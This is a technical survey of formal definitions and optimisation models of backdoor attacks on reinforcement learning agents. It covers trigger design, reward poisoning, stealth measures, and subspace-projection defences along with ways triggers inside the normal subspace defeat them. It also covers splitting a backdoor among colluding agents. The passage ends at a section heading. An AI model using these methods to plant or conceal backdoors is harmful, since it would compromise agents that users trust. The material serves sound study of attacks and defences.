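# Formal definitions and optimisation models of backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning

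## What a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent is, and what a definition must fix

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software to make a series of decisions. The software, called an agent, observes a situation, acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Game-playing programs and robot controllers learn this way. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with the agent's training so that it does its job normally until a particular pattern or condition, called the trigger, appears in what it observes, and then behaves as the attacker chose.

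The idea came from image recognition, where attackers had already shown they could train a network to misclassify any picture carrying a certain mark. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first training-time attack of this kind on reinforcement learning agents built from neural networks, using Atari games. Such an attack is possible whenever someone else contributes to the training, such as a company that rents out computing power, a stranger who publishes a data set, or a developer who supplies the simulator.

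Most researchers would accept that description, but they formalise it differently because "normally" and "as the attacker chose" can each be read in several ways. These readings lead to different attacks and defences.

### The agent and its environment

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to the next, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For example, a delivery robot starts in a warehouse aisle, can reach a loading dock, and has two actions, drive and stop.

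| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | Stop | 1 | The episode ends |
| Aisle | Drive | 0 | The robot reaches the dock |
| Dock | Stop | 1 | The episode ends |
| Dock | Drive | 4 | The robot delivers its load and the episode ends |

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 4 that arrives one step from now counts as 3.6. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can specify a single action for each state or give each action a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$.

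To compare actions the agent needs to know what each is worth in the long run. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation ties each Q-value to the immediate reward and to the Q-values of the next state:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$. Under the policy "always drive", driving is worth 4 at the dock and stopping is worth 1. In the aisle, driving is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ and stopping is worth 1. Driving is worth more in both states, so "always drive" is the best policy, and an agent that learns properly will find it.

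### The trigger, and the two phases of an attack

Suppose the attacker's trigger is a sticker. When the robot's camera sees the sticker, the robot observes "aisle with sticker" instead of "aisle". This is a triggered state, meaning a state as the agent observes it when the trigger is present, and is often written $\tilde s$. Kiourti and colleagues created triggered states by overwriting a 3×3-pixel patch in the corner of the game screen.

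*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that a trigger of this sort changes what the agent perceives but not the true state, so the environment still evolves from where the agent really is. The sticker affects the robot's movement only by changing how the robot acts. In the competitive games of *BACKDOORL* (2021), by contrast, the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent, which change the state of the game itself. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) accordingly separates instant triggers, which occupy a single step, from sequential ones, which unfold over several.

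The target backdoor policy is the policy the attacker wants the agent to learn. For the robot, it might be to drive in the aisle and at the dock, but stop in either place when the sticker is visible. In the training phase, the attacker alters something the agent learns from so that it learns this policy. In the deployment phase, the attacker only needs to show the trigger briefly. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned data sets for three simulated robots and one simulated car, then showed the trained agents a trigger for 20 time steps, about 5% of a run. Average performance fell by 47.4% to 64.7%, depending on the task.

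### Why the definition for classifiers does not carry over

A backdoor is fairly simple to define for a plain function. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who modifies a function so that it behaves differently on one particular input, the trigger, and the same almost everywhere else. An image classifier fits this description well because the label it gives one picture has no effect on the next picture. Poisoning its training is also simple in principle, since the attacker only has to add the same mark to some pictures and change their labels.

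A reinforcement learning agent has no labels for an attacker to rewrite. An attacker on a classifier corrupts pairs of sample and label, whereas an attacker on an agent has to work with records of a state, an action and a reward (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *UNIDOOR*). A reward scores the action the agent took without identifying the action it should have taken. Gong and colleagues ran into this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set without trying anything itself. If the attacker adds the trigger to a record and changes its high reward to a low one, the agent becomes less likely to repeat that action, but not necessarily more likely to take a harmful one. Searching the data for low-reward actions did not solve the problem, because reasonably competent policies had usually collected the data and even their poorer choices need not be bad.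 Gong and colleagues therefore trained a second agent to earn as little reward as possible, to find out which actions were harmful.

Delayed rewards are another difficulty. Suppose the attacker gives the robot $+1$ for stopping and $-1$ for driving whenever it sees the sticker in the aisle, and there is no sticker at the dock. A signal that clear would probably be enough for a classifier, but the robot can still drive on to the dock and collect a reward of 4, which is worth 3.6 after discounting. Driving is therefore worth $-1 + 3.6 = 2.6$ and stopping is worth 1, so the robot drives. The attacker's rewards must exceed 1.8 in size before stopping is better, and that threshold depends on the rewards at the dock, so it differs from task to task. Ma and colleagues tried fixed rewards on 38 backdoor tasks built from six standard environments. Performance fluctuated or collapsed as the reward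 changed, and no single value worked for every task.

Finally, changing a reward in one state can change the best action in another. Say the attacker wants the robot to stop at the dock, and cuts the reward for driving there from 4 to 0.5. Stopping, with a reward of 1, is now the better action at the dock. But by the Bellman equation, driving in the aisle is now worth only $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, less than the 1 for stopping, so the robot also stops in the aisle, where the rewards are unchanged. This spoils the normal behaviour that was supposed to hide the attack. Raising the reward for stopping at the dock from 1 to 4.1 works better. The robot stops at the dock but still drives in the aisle, where driving is worth 3.69, and the change is smaller (3.1 instead of 3.5). The difference between the training reward and the true reward is called the reward distortion. An attacker who wants to keep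 it small has to consider all the states together, which is why recent work treats the attack as an optimisation problem.

### Four choices

A definition must settle where the triggered states lie. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) defines a backdoor through an altered training environment and places triggered states entirely outside the normal state space, so no untampered run produces an observation containing the trigger. This assumption is convenient because a state that never occurs naturally has no true reward, so whatever the attacker teaches there cannot contradict the task. Rathbun et al. concede that attacks can succeed in practice without this condition, as long as triggered states are rare enough in ordinary training.

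Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, deliberately choose rare states within the normal state space as triggers. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, the trigger is a cart position more than 0.5 to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it is a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees. An agent can reach such a state and activate the backdoor without an attacker present, so its performance on its normal task depends partly on how often this happens. Ma and colleagues also treat triggered states as a subset of the state space, but they avoid this problem by measuring stealth only on the other states.

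What counts as success divides the field more visibly. Rathbun and colleagues want one chosen action, $a^+$, and measure the probability that the agent takes it in triggered states. Where actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, an exact match is too much to ask, and Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, measure the distance to the chosen action instead. Others care about damage. Kiourti and colleagues wrote $R(\pi, \mathcal{E})$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal{E}$, with $\pi^*$ for a normally trained policy, $\tilde\pi$ for the backdoored one and $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ for the environment with the trigger present. The attacker then wants to make

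$$R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\tilde\pi, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})$$

as large as possible, subject to two conditions:

$$|R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\tilde\pi, \mathcal{E})| < \epsilon_1, \qquad |R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\pi^*, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})| < \epsilon_2$$

The condition with $\epsilon_1$ keeps the backdoored agent close to normal when no trigger is present. The condition with $\epsilon_2$ requires a normally trained agent to cope with the trigger. Later definitions often omit this second condition, but it is useful. Many networks perform badly when part of their input is overwritten, so without it an attacker could take credit for a weakness that the attack did not cause.

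An attack can make the agent take a chosen action without lowering its return, or lower its return without a chosen action. If the chosen action for the delivery robot is "drive", the attack can succeed every time without lowering the robot's return. If the robot picks at random whenever it sees the sticker, its return falls although the attacker has chosen no action; Kiourti and colleagues count this as an untargeted attack. Zhang and colleagues use both ideas in one paper, defining the target policy in terms of a specified bad action and judging the attack by how far the agent's total reward drops.

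Stealth is even harder to define, and *SleeperNets*, by Rathbun and colleagues, acknowledges that there are several ways to do it. Most papers use clean-task performance, the return of the backdoored agent when no trigger is present. Ma and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring the agent's action probabilities to match those of a normal agent in each state. Two robots can earn the same return by taking different routes, and only the stricter test would distinguish them.

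Other measures concern the traces an attack leaves, and they can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Kiourti and colleagues (2019) poisoned as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and pushed the reward in those states to one end of its normal range. Zhang and colleagues (2025) minimise the squared reward distortion, and their method spreads small changes over many states that contain no trigger. Counting altered records makes the first attack look better hidden, while adding up the size of the alterations might favour the second. Another measure is how faint the trigger is, which matters to a person watching the road at deployment but hardly at all to someone auditing rewards. In the driving task of Gong and colleagues, the trigger was a white square covering 1% of the image.

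The attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* makes it hard to use reward distortion as a general measure of stealth. The attacker supplies the simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards, which the victim computes elsewhere. If the agent doesn't take the attacker's chosen action in a triggered state, the simulator carries out random actions for a while instead of the agent's, and the agent learns to avoid the poor results. The attack would count as perfectly hidden if stealth were measured by changes to the reward function, but an engineer could still notice something wrong by comparing the agent's commands with the robot's movements.

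Finally, a definition must fix what the attacker can see and change, which varies widely across the papers. In *BACKDOORL*, the attacker develops the agent and can depart from normal training at will. Kiourti and colleagues consider a strong attacker, who alters observations, actions and rewards, and a weaker one, who alters only observations and rewards. Gong and colleagues let the attacker change only a stored data set. Zhang and colleagues study what they call a black-box attacker, who can change only the rewards in the agent's memory of past experience and has no prior knowledge of the environment's dynamics or the learning algorithm.

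Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, restrict the attacker differently. Their robot combines a camera with a laser range sensor, and the attacker can place a printed patch in front of the camera but cannot alter the laser readings or the reward function. The same patch therefore appears alongside different laser readings each time. On a physical robot, the *SleeperNets* attack produced the intended behaviour in 21.3% of trials and the *TrojDRL* attack in 34.5%, compared with 83.5% for their own attack, which was designed for this setting. They ran the comparison themselves, on one type of robot, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Even so, a proof that an attack succeeds applies only to the kind of attacker it assumes.

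Five of these papers make the four choices as follows.

| Paper | Triggered states | Success | Stealth | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues | Game frames with a small patch | A chosen action, or a fall in return | Near-normal clean return; few altered frames; rewards within the normal range | Observations and rewards, sometimes actions |
| Gong and colleagues | Observations with a small added pattern | Behaviour close to that of a policy that minimises return | Behaviour close to a normal policy's without the trigger | A stored data set |
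| Rathbun and colleagues, *SleeperNets* | Outside the normal state space | A chosen action | Near-normal clean value | Observations and rewards, after each episode |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rare states inside the normal space | A bad action in the definition, a fall in return in the tests | Small reward distortion; normal behaviour without the trigger | Rewards |
| Rathbun and colleagues, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* | Outside the normal state space | A chosen action, or one close to it | Near-normal clean value | Observations and transitions |

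### Whether a formal definition existed before 2025

In November 2025 Zhang and colleagues described earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning as heuristic and wrote that "there is no formal theoretical definition of the RL backdoor attack problem". The complaint about heuristics has some basis. Kiourti and colleagues had formal objectives in 2019, but their method assigned fixed rewards of $+1$ and $-1$, with no proof that this would achieve those objectives. Rathbun and colleagues made much the same criticism of fixed-reward attacks in *SleeperNets* in 2024.

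At least two papers formally define a backdoor in reinforcement learning. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a pair consisting of a policy and a trigger function. The paper needs this definition to prove a guarantee for a defence that cleans up the agent's observations. After a number of clean interactions of order $D / ((1-\gamma)^4 \epsilon^2)$, where $D$ is the dimension of the state space, the defended agent comes within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable return, even with triggers present. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pair. It has a section headed "Problem Definition of Backdoor Attack in Reinforcement Learning", followed by explicit assumptions and a theorem about attackers who each hide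 one fragment of a backdoor in the policies they share.

*SleeperNets*, also from 2024, gives formal objectives for success and stealth, with theorems that connect them to optimal behaviour in the altered environment. Zhang and colleagues cite neither that paper nor the one by Bharti and colleagues in the paragraph where they make their claim. They do cite *UNIDOOR* there, in which Ma and colleagues write their own objectives as formulas and credit *SleeperNets* with making the target action optimal in theory. Zhang and colleagues' contribution is narrower than a first definition, but still useful. They minimise the size of the reward distortion, subject to the constraint that the agent learns the target policy.

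The field still has no agreed definition. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), on a defence for software that controls mobile radio networks, keeps the 2022 definition, which pairs a policy with a trigger. *PolicyGuard* (2026) instead describes a policy that plays to lose when triggered and to win otherwise. In *BehaviorGuard*, the signs of a successful attack vary with the setting: a sharp fall in return or a persistent target action for a single agent, a lower win rate in competitive play, and poorer coordination in a team.

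The disagreement matters because a guarantee proved under one definition may not hold under another. The defence of Bharti and colleagues assumes that triggers lie in directions along which normal observations hardly vary, and it filters those directions out. The Hopper trigger of Zhang and colleagues is a slightly unusual value of a joint reading that changes whenever the robot moves, so a filter that keeps normal movement would probably let it through.

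## A backdoor defined as a policy and a trigger function

Bharti and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair consisting of a backdoor policy $\pi^\dagger$, which the attacker publishes, and a trigger function $f$, which the attacker keeps. The trigger function determines what to add to the agent's observations once the policy is in use. The definition does not refer to how the policy was trained, so it suits the situation of someone who downloads a trained policy and usually cannot find out how its publisher trained it.

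### What the pair must satisfy

At each step the trigger function takes the states so far and returns a perturbation. The agent then observes

$$s_t^\dagger = s_t + f(s_{0:t})$$

and chooses its action from $\pi^\dagger(s_t^\dagger)$, while the environment moves on from the true state $s_t$. When $f$ returns zero, there is no trigger. Since $f$ can depend on the whole history, the attacker can wait for the moment when a wrong action does most harm.

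Triggering the backdoor once can be enough to greatly reduce the agent's return. In an example from the paper, the agent starts in a state with two actions. Going left gives a reward of 0 at first and 1 at every later step, for a discounted return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Going right gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is 99 for going left and 1 for going right. A single trigger that sends the agent right therefore lowers its return by 98, even though it raises the reward at that step from 0 to 1.

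Three assumptions restrict the pair. First, $\pi^\dagger$ must act exactly like an optimal policy $\pi^*$ on the states that $\pi^*$ visits in normal play. Call this set of states $T$. Outside $T$ the attacker can choose any behaviour, as long as the policy does not change too abruptly:

$$\|\pi^\dagger(s) - \pi^\dagger(s')\|_1 \le L\,\|s - s'\|_2$$

The left side is the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities in two states. It equals 2 when the policy always takes one action in the first state and always takes a different action in the second, so a trigger that causes this change must have a length of at least $2/L$.

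The remaining assumption restricts the directions in which the trigger can change an observation. An observation is a list of $D$ numbers, and in normal play these numbers vary together in some directions and hardly at all in others. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the normal states, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$ measure how much the states vary along each. The top $d$ directions span what Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace, $E$. The trigger function may add perturbations only in its complement, $E^\perp$, which the other $D - d$ directions span. The paper also assumes that normal states stay within bounds in those directions and rarely take extreme values, and that triggered observations have an average length of at most $B$.

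### Removing the trigger by projection

The defence follows from the last assumption. The user runs the downloaded policy for $n$ episodes in a setting the attacker cannot reach, such as a closed test track for a car, and estimates $E$ from the states the policy visits. From then on, the user projects each observation onto the estimated subspace before passing it to the policy. The policy does not change, so the user does not need its training data or the means to retrain it.

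A two-dimensional case shows how this works. Suppose a delivery robot has a speed sensor on each of two wheels, and that the sensors always agree in normal driving. Measured from their average, the readings are $(-2,-2)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, each equally often. Their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

It has eigenvalue 5 in the direction $(1,1)$ and eigenvalue 0 in the direction $(1,-1)$. The safe subspace is therefore the line on which both readings are equal, and projecting onto it replaces each reading with the average of the two.

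If the attacker adds $(3,-3)$, a robot whose true reading is $(1,1)$ observes $(4,-2)$. Normal driving never produces this combination, so the backdoor policy can stop the robot there without revealing the backdoor during normal driving. With the defence in place, the robot averages 4 and $-2$, recovers $(1,1)$ and drives on. The defence removes any trigger along $(1,-1)$ in the same way, however large, and the user doesn't need to know the trigger.

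The guarantee extends this to many dimensions and an imperfectly estimated subspace. Let $V^*$ be the best achievable expected return and $\hat V$ the return of the defended policy under attack, with rewards between 0 and 1. Bharti and colleagues split the gap between the two into three losses. Projecting clean observations discards a little useful information. The trigger causes a further loss after projection onto the true subspace, but this is zero, because the projection of $s + f$ equals the projection of $s$. The third loss comes from using an estimated subspace instead of the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and enough clean samples,

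$$V^* - \hat V \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} \;+\; \epsilon$$

More clean data shrinks $\epsilon$ but not the first term, which depends on how much normal states vary in the discarded directions. For the robot that variation is zero. If the sensors disagreed slightly, with a variance of 0.0001 along $(1,-1)$, and $L$ were 0.5, the first term would be 0.5 out of a maximum return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 50 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the guarantee is much weaker for agents that plan far ahead.

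The method also requires more samples than Bharti and colleagues' abstract suggests, where the number grows in proportion to $D$. In the full theorem, the requirement is this number times $d$, divided by the square of the gap between $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_{d+1}$. The user therefore needs many more episodes when the gap is small and the used and unused directions are hard to tell apart.

In practice far less data seems to be enough. Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games, using backdoored agents they had trained with poisoned rewards. In Boxing the agent observes 32 bytes of the game's memory. The trigger sets one unused byte, always zero in normal play, to 255, and the agent then walks up to its opponent and gets punched repeatedly. In Breakout the agent observes four screens of 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the trigger is a 6×6 square in the corner that makes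 the agent keep the paddle still. They tried 1 to 24 clean samples in Boxing and 2,048 to 36,864 in Breakout. In both games the defended agent's return rose with the number of samples until it matched the return without a trigger. Each point on their curves averages four trials of five episodes.

The user also has to choose $d$. If $d$ is too small, the policy loses information it needs, and if it is too large, the retained dimensions include the trigger's direction. Bharti and colleagues looked for the first sharp drop in the measured variation, which came after 24 dimensions in Boxing and near 20,000 in Breakout. Performance fell on either side of these values.

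Both tests used triggers that suit the defence. An unused byte fully satisfies the assumption about direction, and the corner of the Breakout screen nearly does. The results confirm that the method works when its assumption holds, but an attacker who has read the paper need not choose a trigger that satisfies it.

### Triggers inside the normal subspace

In the wheel-sensor example, the defence fails if the attacker adds $(4,4)$ instead, so that a robot at $(1,1)$ observes $(5,5)$. The two readings agree, so the projection changes nothing. But normal readings never go above 2, so the attacker is free to choose what the policy does at $(5,5)$. The normal states $T$ are only four points on the line that forms the safe subspace $E$, and a backdoor can sit anywhere on the rest of that line. The definition excludes a trigger that is itself a rare normal state, such as the Hopper head angle described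 earlier, because $\pi^\dagger$ must be optimal on all of $T$.

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) built a trigger of this kind for Breakout. The trigger is a single missing tile in the wall, in an arrangement that could plausibly appear on the screen but that the game's mechanics practically rule out. Tiles regularly disappear in normal play, so the pixels involved vary even without the trigger. The projection left the missing tile visible, and the agent's performance did not recover, however many samples were used. Raising the subspace dimension above 25,000 brought only a minor improvement. They also report that the defence took several days to run, longer than training the agent. This is only one trigger in one game, but it shows that the guarantee can fail when its assumption does not hold.

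Many triggers lie partly inside $E$ and partly outside. If the attacker adds $(4,0)$ to the robot's reading of $(1,1)$, the projection turns the observed $(5,1)$ into $(3,3)$. It has removed the part along $(1,-1)$ and kept the rest, and whether the robot still stops depends on what the policy does at $(3,3)$. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) measures this with the ratio

$$\eta = \frac{\|\text{part of the trigger in } E^\perp\|}{\|\text{whole trigger}\|}$$

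which is about 0.71 for the trigger $(4,0)$. The experiments use a controller for mobile radio networks that observes 160 numbers, and triggers that imitate worsening network measurements. The four attacks include BadRL, which poisons only the most sensitive training steps, and Q-Incept, which inserts invented records into the agent's memory.

| Attack | $\eta$ | Share of lost return that projection recovered |
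|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

When the researchers removed the part of each trigger inside $E$ and trained the agents on what remained, the projection recovered 100% of the lost return in all four cases. This result is little more than a check of the algebra, because they had built the triggers to fit the assumption. The table is more informative, but four attacks on one data set can't establish the paper's claim that $\eta$ alone decides the outcome.

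An alarm that measures how far each observation lies from the safe subspace also fails, because $(5,5)$ lies exactly on that subspace. In the radio experiments, this alarm did little better than chance against the three attacks that the projection failed to stop. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal observations, recovered between 94.7% and 100% of the lost return on the same triggers. Such a network can learn where on the line the normal readings stop, which no linear projection can do.

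It also matters that the episodes used to estimate the subspace are clean. When 10% of that data contained the trigger, recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger's direction had become part of the subspace treated as normal.

### Splitting the backdoor among several agents

Gao and colleagues carried the pair over to a group of agents that train separately and then average their policies. Their attackers cut the unused subspace $E^\perp$ into $N$ pieces at right angles to one another. Each attacker trains a policy $\pi_i$ that responds to a trigger $f_i$ within one piece, and the full trigger is the average

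$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

With two attackers and two unused directions, the fragments might be $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and the full trigger $(1.5,1.5)$. The attackers hope that each shared policy looks less suspicious than one containing the whole backdoor.

Their theorem compares the intended backdoor with the average of the fragments:

$$\left\|\pi(s_t + f) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(s_t + f_i)\right\| \le 2LB$$

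The theorem rules nothing out in the case an attacker cares about most, where the trigger makes the agent switch completely from one action to another. Such a trigger must have length at least $2/L$. Since it is at right angles to the safe subspace, $B$ must be at least about as large, which makes the bound 4 or more, but two sets of action probabilities can never differ by more than 2 in total. The bound also does not shrink as agents join or training continues.

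The experiments give better support. In Breakout and in Seaquest, a submarine game, the combined attack lowered the agent's score about as much as TrojDRL did under three different poisoning schemes. The experiments did not try to detect the fragments, so only the argument supports the claim that they are harder to find. A maze demonstration in the same paper splits an obstacle between two attackers, and an honest agent that learns from both takes the longer route even in a maze with no obstacle. This harm needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor as the paper defines the term.

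For a defender the split changes little at deployment. Every fragment lies in $E^\perp$, so the projection that removes one removes them all.

### Planning the policy and the trigger together

In the formulations so far, the attacker fixes the trigger and then finds a policy to go with it. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025), the attacker chooses both at once. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also makes the trigger a decision variable, but its trigger still alters what the agent observes. In Wei and colleagues' model, the agent observes the true state and the trigger disturbs the environment itself, for example by putting a motor slightly out of step.

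The attacker has a short list of altered transition probabilities and picks one at each step. It sees the state only some of the time, so the trigger, written $\kappa$, bases each choice on a limited memory of recent observations. Two conditions keep the attack hidden. No disturbance may change the probability of any transition by more than a small fixed amount, and the published policy must be nearly optimal in the undisturbed environment. Subject to the first condition, the attacker solves

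$$\max_{\pi^\dagger,\,\kappa}\; V_1(\pi^\dagger, \kappa) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_0(\pi^\dagger) \ge (1-\beta)\,V_0^*$$

Here $V_1$ is the attacker's expected return with the trigger active, $V_0$ is the victim's return without it, $V_0^*$ is the best value $V_0$ can take, and $\beta$ is the share of normal performance that the attacker may give up. Bharti and colleagues required the backdoored policy to match an optimal policy exactly in normal play, whereas Wei and colleagues let the attacker trade some normal performance for a more damaging attack.

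They solve the problem as a game between two players who share the attacker's goal. One chooses the victim's actions from the true state, and the other chooses the disturbance from memory. Neither needs to know the transition probabilities, only to be able to run a simulator. After $m$ simulated runs with total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_m$, the method estimates how a player's return changes with its parameters $\theta$:

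$$\nabla_\theta V \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)$$

Here $o_t^i$ is what the player observes at step $t$ of run $i$, and $a_t^i$ is the action it takes. Moving $\theta$ in this direction makes the actions in high-reward runs more likely. If the policy currently satisfies the constraint, the method updates both players to raise the attacker's return. If not, it updates only the policy, to raise its normal return. It repeats this process until the parameters settle at a local optimum.

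The test uses a robot on a 6×6 grid, with rewards of 20 and 2 at two kinds of flag, a penalty of 10 at traps, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The robot normally reaches the cell it aims for with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The attacker can change the probability of slipping to each side to 0 or 0.3, and sees the robot's position 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$ and an attacker who wants only to lower the robot's reward, the policy earns 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it.

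The backdoor causes only part of that drop. With $\beta = 0$ the attacker has to publish an optimal policy, which an honest engineer might also have trained, and the trigger still reduces its return to 7.67. By choosing a worse policy, the attacker reduces the return further, to 1.27. Kiourti and colleagues' requirement that a normally trained agent cope with the trigger would have exposed this effect, but Wei and colleagues have no such requirement.

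The disturbances are also larger than the paper states. It gives the limit on changes as 0.2, but raising the chance of slipping to 0.3 on each side cuts the chance of reaching the intended cell from 0.8 to 0.4. A robot that misses its target cell 60% of the time instead of 20% would probably be noticed.

In another run, the attacker earns 20 when the robot reaches a low-value flag and 10 when it falls into a trap. The robot's return drops to $-1.40$ and the attacker's rises to 4.73. Oddly, the robot does worse than in the first run, where the attacker's only aim was to harm it. If the two runs differed only in the attacker's rewards, the first had settled on a local optimum well short of the worst case, and 1.27 understates the harm such an attacker could do.

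This backdoor differs from the one Bharti and colleagues defined. The policy favours routes that become dangerous when the robot slips more often. In any given state it acts the same way with or without the trigger, and it has no hidden response to an odd observation. Projecting the observations would not help, because they are all genuine.

### What can be checked on a finished policy

Anyone who has both the policy and the trigger can test a claimed backdoor without any record of the training. They can run the policy with and without the trigger, compare the returns, and measure how much of the trigger lies outside the normal subspace. A user who has only the policy cannot run this test. Clean runs alone cannot rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored policy by definition behaves perfectly in all of them. The projection still protects this user against every trigger in $E^\perp$, whether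 or not the trigger is known.

The definition also does not distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental one. Even an honestly trained network learns nothing about states it never visits during training. If it happens to act badly in some of them, the network and any trigger that leads there together satisfy the definition. This may not matter much to a user who wants protection from harm, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to establish whether a supplier cheated.

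The definition also does not specify how the attacker produces the policy. Apart from the limit on abrupt changes, the attacker can choose any behaviour in the states outside $T$. An attacker who can only tamper with training data has to get a learning algorithm to produce that behaviour, and the pair $(\pi^\dagger, f)$ does not show whether this is possible or how many rewards the attacker would have to alter. Bharti and colleagues, and later Vyas and colleagues, used the poisoning method of Kiourti and colleagues to make the policies they tested. Wei and colleagues suggest planning the backdoor policy first and then computing the poisoned data that would teach it, but they leave that to future work.

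## A backdoor defined by an altered training environment

A backdoor can be defined by the training that produces it, using two environments. The victim believes the agent is learning in an MDP $M$, but tampering makes it learn in another MDP, $M'$. If the target backdoor policy is optimal in $M'$, a good enough learning algorithm will find it. This policy usually takes the same action $a^+$ in every triggered state.

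This definition allows anyone who knows the attacker's changes to check an attack before training an agent. They can compute the Q-values in $M'$ and see whether $a^+$ has the highest value in triggered states and whether the best normal behaviour is still optimal.

### Fixed rewards

The fixed rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ that Kiourti and colleagues assigned in triggered states are the simplest change of this kind. With a general constant $c$, the rule is

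$$r(\tilde s, a) = \begin{cases} +c & \text{if } a = a^+ \\ -c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty matters as much as the bonus because the agents in these experiments learned by comparing an action's Q-value with the value of the state, $V(s)$, the expected discounted reward from $s$ onwards under the current policy. An action becomes more likely if its Q-value is higher than $V(s)$. If every action earned $+1$ in a triggered state, $V(s)$ would rise too, and the bonus would not favour the target action. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also overrides the agent's choices, forcing the target action in half of the triggered states and some other action in the rest, so that training includes many examples of both.

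Across six Atari games, agents backdoored with this rule took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. In Breakout, a backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 consecutive triggered frames, compared with 723 for a normally trained agent that saw the same patch.

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues call this approach static reward poisoning because the two values are the same in every state and task. They give two small environments in which it fails.

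In the first, the agent begins in a state called Start. The target action earns nothing further. The other action, $a_1$, leads to a state called Survive, where the agent collects $c$ at every step, with or without the trigger. When the trigger is present in Start, the two actions are worth

$$Q(a^+) = c, \qquad Q(a_1) = -c + \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target action is worth 1 and the other is worth 8, so the agent never learns the target action. This happens whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3. The paper gives a threshold of 1/2 because its sum leaves the first reward in Survive undiscounted, but the conclusion is the same.

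In the second environment the agent learns the target action, but its normal behaviour suffers. Two routes lead to a finish worth $c$. The fast route passes through one state on the way and the slow route through two, so the fast one is better in the clean environment. During training, the trigger appears in a share $\beta$ of states, and an agent that has learned the target action earns $c$ each time. The slow route has one more state in which this can happen:

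$$Q(\text{slow}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2\beta c + \gamma^3 c, \qquad Q(\text{fast}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2 c$$

The slow route is better when $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. With $c = 1$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the slow route is worth 1.069 and the fast route is worth 1.030. The agent therefore takes the slow route even when there is no trigger, which could reveal the attack.

In both examples the environment's ordinary rewards equal $c$, so they grow along with the attacker's. The examples therefore prove that every $c$ fails in some environment, but not that every $c$ fails in a given one. In a particular environment, where the ordinary rewards are fixed, raising $c$ helps the attacker in the first example but hurts in the second. If those rewards are fixed at 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the agent in the first example takes the target action only if $c$ is above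 about 5.5. The agent in the second switches to the slow route once $c$ passes about 2.1, so no single value works in both. This fits the finding of Ma and colleagues that no fixed reward worked on all of their 38 tasks.

### An environment built around the target policy

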